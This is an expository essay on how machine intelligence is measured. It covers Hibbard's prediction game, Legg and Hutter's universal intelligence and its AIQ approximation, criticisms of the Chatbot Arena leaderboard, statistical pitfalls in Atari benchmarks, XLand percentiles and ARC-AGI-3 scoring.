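In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard avoided having to pick opponents by including all of them up to a limit on computing time. His game is a version of matching pennies. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Both remember all earlier rounds. The predictor counts as having learned to predict the evader if it wins every round from some point on.

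Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, some predictor learns to predict every evader that stays within the limit. In round n, the predictor lists all evader programs up to length n, runs each one on the history of the game for as long as the limit allows, and discards those that don't reproduce the evader's moves so far. It then predicts that the evader will make the same next move as the first program left on the list. The real evader's program eventually appears on the list and stays there. Programs that come before it can cause errors, but each is discarded after its first error, and there are only finitely many of them, so the errors eventually stop.

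An evader can likewise work out what a predictor will do and choose the other digit. So the side with enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents wins. A player that flips a fair coin still wins half the rounds against anyone, but a program that only imitates randomness will lose to a sufficiently powerful opponent.

Hibbard's 2011 paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* turned the game into a measure of intelligence. He arranged evaders in levels with increasingly long time limits, and defined an agent's intelligence as the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. He objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to simple environments, which are usually easy, and counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn. His measure gives credit for predicting harder opponents and ignores early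 mistakes.

The measure also fixes the problem with counting bits that the subtraction and satisfiability example showed, because it defines difficulty as the computing time available to the opponent. But an agent that fails to predict one evader in the first level scores zero, even if it can predict nearly all the evaders in the hundredth. Another problem is that the measure ignores how long an agent takes to learn, so an agent that needs a billion rounds can still pass. Hibbard addressed slow learning in a version for machines with finite memory, where the levels limit the number of internal states an evader can have and the score includes the number of rounds the agent needs before its errors stop.

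Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, keep the original measure's idea of judging a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it defeats can grow. They consider Hibbard's numbering of the levels somewhat arbitrary and replace it with several alternatives. One uses big-O notation from computer science. A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns to predict every evader whose running time grows no faster than a multiple of n². This gives a set of nested classes instead of a number.

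In other versions the score is an infinite ordinal, a number larger than every whole number. Real numbers can't serve as these scores. Suppose that f_0, f_1, f_2 and so on are functions whose growth rates score above 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function f_0(n) + f_1(n) + ... + f_n(n) eventually outgrows every one of them, so its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does.

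Nobody can compute these scores in general. For Hibbard's original measure, Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can even determine, for every pair of predictors, which has the higher score. For example, one predictor might always output 1, while a second does the same until some other program halts and then switches to a much better strategy. The second has the higher score exactly when the other program eventually halts, and no general method can determine whether a program will halt.

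Alexander and Hibbard suggest that we could still apply the idea to an AI with general abilities by instructing it to play the predictor. They concede that the AI might be brilliant at other things and poor at this game, and that one could equally well use its chess Elo rating. In favour of their game, they point out that prediction seems closely connected with intelligence and that there is no best possible predictor, since for any predictor we can construct another that defeats all the same evaders and at least one more.

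Hibbard also ran a small version of the game on a computer in 2008. The players used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour, and each player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually got all the memory and kept it. Hibbard took this as evidence that the game is an unstable arms race even with modest resources. But the rules gave the winner of each round an advantage in the next, so a runaway lead isn't very surprising. When he made the players choose at random more often, neither could keep all the memory.

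### Contests between language models

Actual contests use a much smaller set of opponents. TextArena began with 57 text games, had 74 when Guertler and colleagues published their 2025 paper, and has over 100 according to *Skill Issue* (2026). Of the 74, 16 are for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. Models play online against each other and against people, and the leaderboard groups all the people as a single player called "Humanity". By the time of the 2025 paper, 283 models had taken part, including 64 that the organisers hosted.

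The organisers also tag each game with up to five of ten skills, such as bluffing, planning and memory, and estimate a model's level in each skill as a weighted average of its results in the games tagged with it. These estimates could show that two models with similar overall ratings have different strengths. But the organisers choose the tags and weights by judgement, so a low score for bluffing means only that the model did badly in games they associate with bluffing.

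The early results also show that losing a game doesn't always mean a model played it badly. Some reasoning models revealed their cards or secret roles to their opponents during the game, and Guertler and colleagues warn that results depend partly on whether a model understands the rules and the format. This is the same problem of misunderstood instructions, and contests don't remove it. *Skill Issue* offers a way to investigate one part of it. Its multilingual version of TextArena changes the language in which players see the game but keeps the rules, legal moves and rewards the same, so any change in a model's results must come from the language.

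In Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The organisers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Because users judge the answers, the contest can compare models on requests that have no answer key, and users bring new prompts every day.

Chatbot Arena fails the test of interaction, however, because the two models answer separately and can't react to each other, like the agents in their two mazes. The ratings therefore show which answers people prefer, not how a model handles a rival. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences. That seems too strong as a general claim, since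 voters can often tell a correct answer from a wrong one, but it is more convincing for difficult questions. Guertler and colleagues expect answers to become harder for people to judge as models approach or pass the level of experts, which is one reason they used games, where the rules determine the winner.

Arena scores depend on the prompts as much as on the voters. Marris, Liu and colleagues argue in *Deviation Ratings* (2025) that the Arena is a three-player game between two models and a prompt. A score that ignores the prompt can fail to show that a model excels at one kind of request. Anyone can also submit any prompt as often as they like, so someone could raise a model's score by repeating requests that it handles well.

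The most thorough criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on two million of the Arena's contests and examined 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena in a single month before it released Llama 4.

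This practice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 27 equally good versions and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best one also picks a better model, which is legitimate as long as the public gets that model. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

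Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often models appeared. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The data are valuable because future votes will be on similar prompts. In one experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain may not carry over to other tasks.

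The organisers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and their official list of retired models had only 47. This can distort the ratings because Bradley-Terry uses shared opponents to compare models that never faced each other, and assumes that their chances of winning stay the same over time. If users' requests change after a model is removed, its old results no longer show how it would do against the current models.

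Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because many of them worked at Cohere, which had several open-weight models in the Arena. They began to investigate after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its commercial rivals. They disclose this, and also that Cohere tested private versions of its own models for the study. They contacted the organisers in November 2024, and in December the organisers published a policy committing them to consistent sampling. Singh and colleagues believe their questions were part of the reason, but report that they still saw differences afterwards.

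"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the Arena's organisers publish every score permanently, limit how many private versions a company can test (to three at a time, for example), and retire commercial and open models at equal rates, with a public list of removals. It also recommends that they return to a sampling method they had proposed, which favours pairs of models whose relative strength is still uncertain. These changes would make the schedule fairer and the ratings more accurate. However, a company could still raise its models' ratings by training them on whatever voters tend to like, because voters decide which model wins.

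## Average performance over all computable environments

A rating describes an agent only relative to its opponents. Legg and Hutter wanted a score that would stay the same regardless of which other agents existed, so they judge an agent by the rewards it earns in many environments. Y ranks first in the example by this kind of measure, with a plain average of 0.70 over the maze, the auction and the foraging task, compared with 0.53 for Z and 0.40 for X. Someone had to pick those three environments, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, includes every environment a computer could simulate.

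They began with informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.

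An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each response it might give. The responses can be random, as in a coin toss, where a program can calculate that heads has a probability of 1/2 even though it can't predict the toss. Without the restriction to computable environments, the sum would include environments that have no finite description, and nobody could run those as a test. The restriction doesn't seem to exclude the real world, since a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

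The total reward needs a limit, or an agent could collect an infinite amount in a single environment. Researchers usually limit it by discounting later rewards, for example by multiplying a reward k steps away by 0.95^k. But an agent that discounts at this rate has little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore use no discount and only require that the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1, whether it comes early or late.

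### Why simple environments count for more

K measures an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, so simple patterns have a low K. For example, a very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros, but an irregular string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight, just as it halves the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit.

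Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what we have seen. Almost anyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem at every step, because many hypotheses fit its observations. For the test to reward sensible guesses on average, it must give simple environments more weight.

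Legg and Hutter also answer critics who thought the "no free lunch" theorem ruled out any universal measure. According to this theorem, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights are unequal.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. One with elaborate rules might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that even an agent that does nothing is optimal. Legg and Hutter still give it a low weight, because Occam's razor is about how complex a model of the world is, not how hard it is to get rewards in that world.

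### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check their formula by estimating how it would rank some familiar agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue also scores very low. It gets nearly all the reward available in chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight.

A simple learning program should beat it. This program keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It will get some reward in a great many environments. But it can't, for example, learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that rewards switching, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. A version that remembers the last two steps can learn to do this.

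Both versions fail in an environment modeled on a playground slide. In step k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Over two steps, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that adds up the next two rewards will climb.

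Legg and Hutter argue that each improvement raises Υ, but they don't calculate any scores. A longer memory might not raise Υ, because it gives the agent a larger table to fill and may slow its learning.

Υ is essentially the reward an agent could expect if its environment were drawn at random with weights 2^(−K). To maximise it, an agent would consider every environment that could have produced its history so far, weight each by its simplicity and by how probable it made that history, and then choose the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter had already defined such an agent, AIXI, so no agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI. Because he and Legg derived their measure from his work on AIXI, AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. A more informative result is that AIXI's performance provably approaches the optimum in every environment where a general agent's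 can.

AIXI is uncomputable, and Υ does not depend on how much computation an agent needs. A huge table of prepared answers could therefore score as highly as a clever algorithm. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they only cared how well the agent performs. They were unsure where people would rank, but thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

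### Testing agents on random programs

Nobody can compute Υ. K is the length of the shortest program that produces an environment's behaviour, so to find it we would have to check that no shorter program does the same. Some of those programs run for ever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. The sum that defines Υ also has infinitely many terms, and each can involve an endless interaction.

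An earlier test, the C-test, replaced K with a computable measure that also counts running time. It asks people to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and grades each sequence by its complexity. But according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. Legg and Veness found a way to avoid calculating complexity at all.

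Legg and Veness write programs at random, one symbol at a time, until an end marker comes up. A program of n bits then has a probability of 2^(−n), so the sampling already gives short programs the extra weight they need, and an agent's scores can simply be averaged. Every program that produces a given environment now contributes to its weight, not only the shortest, though the shortest still contributes most. They call the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

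Legg and Veness wrote the environments as programs in BF, a language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and repeating. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance. In each step, the test gives the program a record of the agent's actions and runs it. The first value the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that couldn't read the agent's actions, couldn't write a response, or took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random gets an average reward of zero.

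"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" drops Υ's limit on total reward, because there is no way to tell whether a random program will stay within it. Its measure, AIQ, instead adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, so it approximates the idea behind Υ more than its exact value.

With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

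- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward.
- HLQ(λ) works similarly but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and uses random simulations to plan ahead.

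Legg and Veness had expected this order. All the learning agents did worse with fewer steps, and MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, probably because its complex model takes a long time to learn. The others stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it ran more simulations before each action. Giving it a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

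Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of the reward and the observation, and allowed programs more computing time. None of these changes made a qualitative difference. But all these variants use the same language, and the agents' ranking could change under a very different one. Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. They also chose agents whose order seemed clear in advance, so the experiment is better evidence that the test works in easy cases than that it could settle a disputed one.

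A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), closely matched the original scores for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but not for MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI is the most interesting of these agents because it ranked first in the original test and was the only one whose rank depended on the test's length. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test of machine intelligence, despite several known limitations. More recently, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues used the same branch of mathematics in *SuperARC* to test abstraction and prediction in frontier AI models.

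### How much weight the simplest environments carry

The weights that make the sum finite also make it depend mostly on the simplest environments. Suppose, for illustration, that the maze in the example has a program four bits shorter than the auction's or the foraging task's. Four bits is half the space a computer normally uses to store one letter, but the maze then counts 16 times as much as either of the others, and X overtakes Y by 0.82 to 0.78.

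Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, consider this a serious flaw. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most four bits would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, where more interesting things might happen. A genius who is bad at simple things would get a low score. They also doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all of them. Hibbard's hierarchy of evaders was partly a response to the same problem.

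The 95% can only be an illustration, because in the kind of language that Legg and Hutter specify, the weights can't add up to more than 1, and 16 environments with a weight of at least 1/16 each would leave nothing for any others. The weight was much less concentrated in BF. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs, slightly under 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and a substantial share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, but many of those with around 30 looked incomprehensible to them. One reason for the difference is that they had already discarded programs that couldn't interact with the agent, many of which are presumably short. However, a program's length is only an upper limit on the complexity of its environment, because a much shorter program may do the same thing.

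Another reply is that complex environments are full of simple patterns. An environment might behave like one simple environment if the agent's first action is "left" and like another if it is "right". Its program is about as long as both of theirs together, but the agent faces only one of them. In other cases, the complicated part of an environment might appear only after one particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions. An agent that chooses at random has less than a one in a million chance of finding it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that results in complex environments already largely reflect how well an agent handles simple patterns. If so, giving more weight to complex environments would change the scores less than the lengths of their programs suggest.

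There are several ways to shift weight away from the simplest environments. Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it isn't clear where to set the minimum, that weak agents need simple environments to show any ability at all, and that complex ones take longer to test reliably. Another option, which they take from the statistician Chris Wallace, is to let the weights fall much more slowly while still adding up to 1. This spreads the weight over more environments, but however slowly the weights fall, some finite set of environments must still carry 95% of the total. A plain average over more and more environments has the opposite problem. Only finitely many environments are simple, so their share shrinks towards zero, and the result eventually depends only on extremely complex ones.

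There is also a case for giving simple tasks some weight. Vadinský contrasts AIQ with the Turing test, which treats success in one complex task, passing for a human in conversation, as sufficient. AIQ also tests agents directly on simple tasks, which can reveal that an agent is as narrow as the chess computer Deep Blue. This justifies including simple environments, but not letting them determine most of the score.

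### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose adapting the test to the agent instead of fixing one set of weights for all agents. Their "anytime" test adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level, so that it can assess both weak and strong agents in a limited time. It also takes account of time, since it has to work for both very slow and very fast agents. The tester can stop at any point and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

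Several other changes make the test practical. Complexity is now the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of steps, which a computer can calculate. The test also excludes environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its rewards. In many programming languages, some of the shortest programs always give the same reward, so testing agents on them takes time without revealing any difference between them. Mistakes can still be irreversible, as long as the agent's later actions still affect its rewards. A lost position in draughts would be unacceptable if every move led to the same defeat, but the tester could fix this by giving more points for losing later.

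Rewards range from −1 to 1, and every environment must give a random agent an average reward of zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered this better than limiting the total reward to 1. With such a limit, an environment typically gives most of its reward early, which favours hasty agents over those that explore first. If rewards are never negative, even a random agent's total grows as the test goes on, so a high total may only mean that the test was long.

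### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test, without the adaptive part, to a Q-learning program and 20 people, who were doctoral students and staff from a university department. Each played seven games on small networks of three to nine cells, with 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see everything but had to find out which character was which. The human version used neutral symbols so that the characters' appearance wouldn't reveal this.

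The program averaged 0.259 per move and the people 0.237, where random play would average zero. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the two were equally good. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.07, so the people's true average could have been anywhere from about 0.09 below the program's to about 0.05 above it. Both did worse when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex, and this relationship was stronger for the program (a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.26 for the people).

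Insa-Cabrera and colleagues helped the program by choosing its settings from 400 combinations, each tried for 1,000 sessions in random environments of the same kind. But the people could carry over what they learned from one game to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they inferred that the test wasn't general enough to show the real difference between it and people, rather than that the two are equally intelligent. They thought more complex environments and longer games might change the results, but weren't confident that these would favour people. Some of the hardest patterns already seemed very difficult to the human players, and Q-learning learns slowly, so it benefits from longer games.

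They mainly suspected that the test used the wrong distribution of environments. Weighting by simplicity makes very simple patterns common, and they believed that it also left no room for rich interaction, even in complex environments. Good and Evil, for instance, never reacted to the player. They wanted to give more weight to environments that respond to the agent and let it build on earlier knowledge and deal with other agents. Legg and Veness offered the narrower explanation that the games came from a small family with simple random patterns, not from the full range of programs, and that algorithms are well suited to finding such patterns.

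Concluding from this result that the test is faulty assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Someone who defines intelligence as Υ could instead accept a modest human score, which Legg and Hutter had thought possible. The experiment can't settle this, because seven small networks with one type of rule are a very poor sample of all computable environments. Games in which opponents react and knowledge can be reused would probably separate people from Q-learning much more clearly. But somebody would have to choose those games and decide how much each should count, choices that Legg and Hutter had hoped to make unnecessary.

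## Performance over a chosen suite of environments

Most researchers who compare agents pick a finite set of environments, usually called a suite or a benchmark, run every agent on it and combine the scores. Universal intelligence can't be computed, but anyone with the software and enough computing power can run agents on 50 games, and others can run the same 50 to check the result. Researchers can also choose tasks that people care about. A company that wants an agent to fix bugs will learn more from a hundred real bugs than from 100,000 random BF programs.

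A score on a chosen suite describes the agent only on the tasks in that suite. A tester has to choose the tasks, put their scores on a common scale, combine the scores, and estimate how much the result would change if someone repeated the test. Any of these steps can change which agent ranks first.

Tasks are often chosen informally, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its suite of short puzzle games, lists strict conditions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without having seen it before. A random policy must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, so solving one takes at least 13 bits of optimisation power, though the foundation made exceptions for easy opening levels. The games must also differ from one another. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more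 than half as long as two separate solutions put together. Near copies give one skill extra weight. If the tester in the example added two more mazes like the first, X's plain average would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and overtake Z's.

Published tasks become less useful once developers train on them. The foundation suspects that this happened to its earlier suites, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of coloured grids encoded as numbers. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours for the numbers, although the prompt didn't include the colour code. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones for scoring. This protects the test, but outsiders can't repeat it.

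### Atari and the trouble with averages

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues released in 2013, made more than 50 games for the Atari 2600 console into a suite for testing agents. Each game has its own way of awarding points, so researchers usually normalise the scores:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

An agent that plays at random scores 0, and one that plays as well as an average human scores 1. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the average human earns 1,200, an agent that earns 900 points scores 0.7.

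These scores have no upper limit, so a single game can raise the mean a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) mentions two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, that scored above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 on one game in a suite of 55 adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as going from random play to human level on every game.

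Many researchers reported the median instead, which a single game can hardly distort. But the median of 55 games is the 28th-highest score, so an agent could score zero on its 27 worst games without lowering its median. An agent can do well by the mean with very high scores on a few games, or by the median with decent scores on slightly more than half.

Both numbers can also be very noisy. Training an algorithm five times on each Atari game took more than 1,000 days of processor time, so researchers typically did only three to ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues studied the consequences on Atari 100k, a version that takes less computation, with 26 games and only two or three hours of play for an agent. They trained five influential algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a researcher with less computing power might have reported.

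The median scores varied so much that a comparison could easily rank two algorithms in the wrong order. For example, DER may well be better than OTR, although OTR scored higher in the published results. The median was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the one with 100 runs, while its lead over another algorithm was only 0.08. Reducing the uncertainty to a negligible level would take 50 to 100 runs.

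Some of the published scores weren't comparable, because researchers usually reported how well an agent played at the end of training, but some reported the best score it reached at any point. Reporting the best score made an algorithm called CURL look better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same generous rule, it scored far higher than CURL.

They recommend three tools that work with a handful of runs:

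- The interquartile mean pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores, and averages the rest. If the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 50, the mean is 6.75, the median is 0.5 and the interquartile mean is 0.6. It resists outliers almost as well as the median but takes far fewer runs to detect a real improvement.
- A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it. An agent whose curve is never lower than another's, and is higher somewhere, is better by any reasonable average. With many tasks this is rare, because the curves usually cross. On the Atari suite, for example, the algorithm IQN seems better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above and worse below that.
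- A stratified bootstrap interval shows how uncertain a combined score is. The tester draws runs at random, with replacement, from the existing runs of each game, recalculates the combined score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It was reliable with as few as ten runs per game, but too narrow with three.

These tools cast doubt on many published improvements. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how likely a supposedly better algorithm was to beat the older one on a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50–70% for several claimed improvements and 40–50% for one. It doesn't reflect the size of the improvement, so a low value doesn't rule out large gains on a few games.

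The bootstrap draws new runs but keeps the same games, so its intervals can't show how the ranking would change with other games. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the scores, so an agent that fails completely in a fifth of its runs scores no lower than one that does passably in them. Agarwal and colleagues also offer the optimality gap, which does count such failures. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, so very high scores on some games can't make up for failures on others. Some newer Atari algorithms ranked lower on this measure, apparently because they had improved on the games where they already beat humans and got worse on the others.

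### XLand's percentiles

Total failures are a central concern of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). The DeepMind team built XLand, a huge space of tasks in simulated 3D worlds, most with two or three players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agent earns a reward for each step in which its goal is satisfied, for up to 900 steps.

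Even a perfect agent would earn far more reward in some of these tasks than in others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the tasks with the largest rewards. Dividing by the best possible reward would correct for this, but that reward is unknown, so Stooke and colleagues use the best that known agents achieve instead. For each goal, they take the agent's average reward across worlds when it faces the least favourable mixture of goals and policies for the other players. They then divide this by the highest reward that any mixture of known agents achieves under the same conditions, giving a score between 0 and 1.

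As training produces better agents, the divisor grows, and an old agent's score falls even though the agent hasn't changed. Legg and Hutter had rejected IQ-style measures for machines for this reason. Stooke and colleagues see this as unavoidable in multiplayer games, where finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem.

Stooke and colleagues also had to decide how to combine the scores. An agent can fail completely on a small group of tasks and still have a high average over thousands. Its worst score would reveal the failure, but that measure is useless if any task is impossible, because every agent then gets zero. They instead sort an agent's scores from lowest to highest and record the score at each percentile from 0 (the worst score) to 50 (the median), which makes 51 numbers. If the numbers first rise above zero at the 8th percentile, the agent earned some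 reward in at least 92% of tasks.

One agent counts as better than another if it scores at least as high at each of these percentiles and higher at one or more. If each agent scores higher at some percentile, the two are incomparable. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on 90% of tasks and zero on the rest, while a second scores 0.3 on every task. The second leads at the lowest percentiles and the first at the others, so neither counts as better, even though their averages are 0.81 and 0.30. To rank them, a tester would have to decide how heavily to penalize a total failure.

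This method ranks Y above Z and Z above X. With three tasks, the percentiles up to the 50th run from an agent's worst score to its middle one. The worst and middle scores are 0.60 and 0.70 for Y, 0.50 and 0.50 for Z, and 0.10 and 0.20 for X. Dividing each score by the best score in its task first would give the same order. X's 0.90 in the maze has no effect because it lies above the 50th percentile. If the comparison ran up to the 100th percentile, X could not be ranked against Y or Z.

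Stooke and colleagues chose this cut-off to reward broad ability, and to give no credit to an agent that is expert at fewer than half the games and scores nothing on the rest. But two agents with the same results on their weaker half of tasks count as equal, even if one is far better on the stronger half.

The percentiles also depend on which tasks the tester includes. XLand has more than 10^37 possible two-player games by one estimate, and a random sample of a few thousand could miss whole kinds of them. Stooke and colleagues therefore built their test set of 11,746 tasks by sampling evenly across features such as how competitive a game is and how many ways there are to satisfy a goal. This test set contains more unusual games than a random sample would, so failures on them show up at higher percentiles.

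### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

An Atari or XLand score measures how much reward an agent collects, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions it needs to work out an unfamiliar game and win it. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It isn't told the rules or the aim. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score.

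For each level that the agent completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number for a fairly efficient human who completed the level. An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. Levels it doesn't complete score zero. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the limit too, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text sets it at 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula above. The Decoder reported a limit of 1.0, so anyone comparing scores should check which version of the rule produced them.)

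The levels get harder, so the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, and the last level accounts for a third of the score. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes the first four levels can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The overall result is the average across games.

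Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, while one that matches the human on the first three levels and never completes the fourth gets 6/15, or 40%. Many people would call the first agent more competent because it won the game. The foundation chose the square because it thought 50% was too much credit for taking twice as many actions, which is a judgement about how much efficiency is worth.

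When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models that the ARC Prize Foundation tested. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. With those features, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% score with other models' results on the standard harness.

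ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need many more actions than people, even in the games it solved. Instead, a frontier model that understood a game's mechanics generally played about as efficiently as a human. If this is typical, counting completed levels would have ranked these models in much the same way. The squared term still matters for agents that solve games by brute force, since they complete levels without learning quickly.

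ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Inferring one ability from many tests

When agents reach the top of a suite, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the old and new scores are no longer comparable. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to connect them. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ gets a question right is

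P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak from strong test-takers. At θ = b, the probability is 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo system, with the question in place of the opponent.

Suppose, with invented numbers and a = 1 throughout, that an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard test and scores 50%. Its odds of success there are 1 to 1, four times the old model's odds of 1 to 4. The formula implies that its odds on the easy test will also be four times the old model's, 36 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, which means a score of about 97%. The tester can place both models on one scale even though they share only one test. With enough overlapping tests, the same method can connect models that share none.

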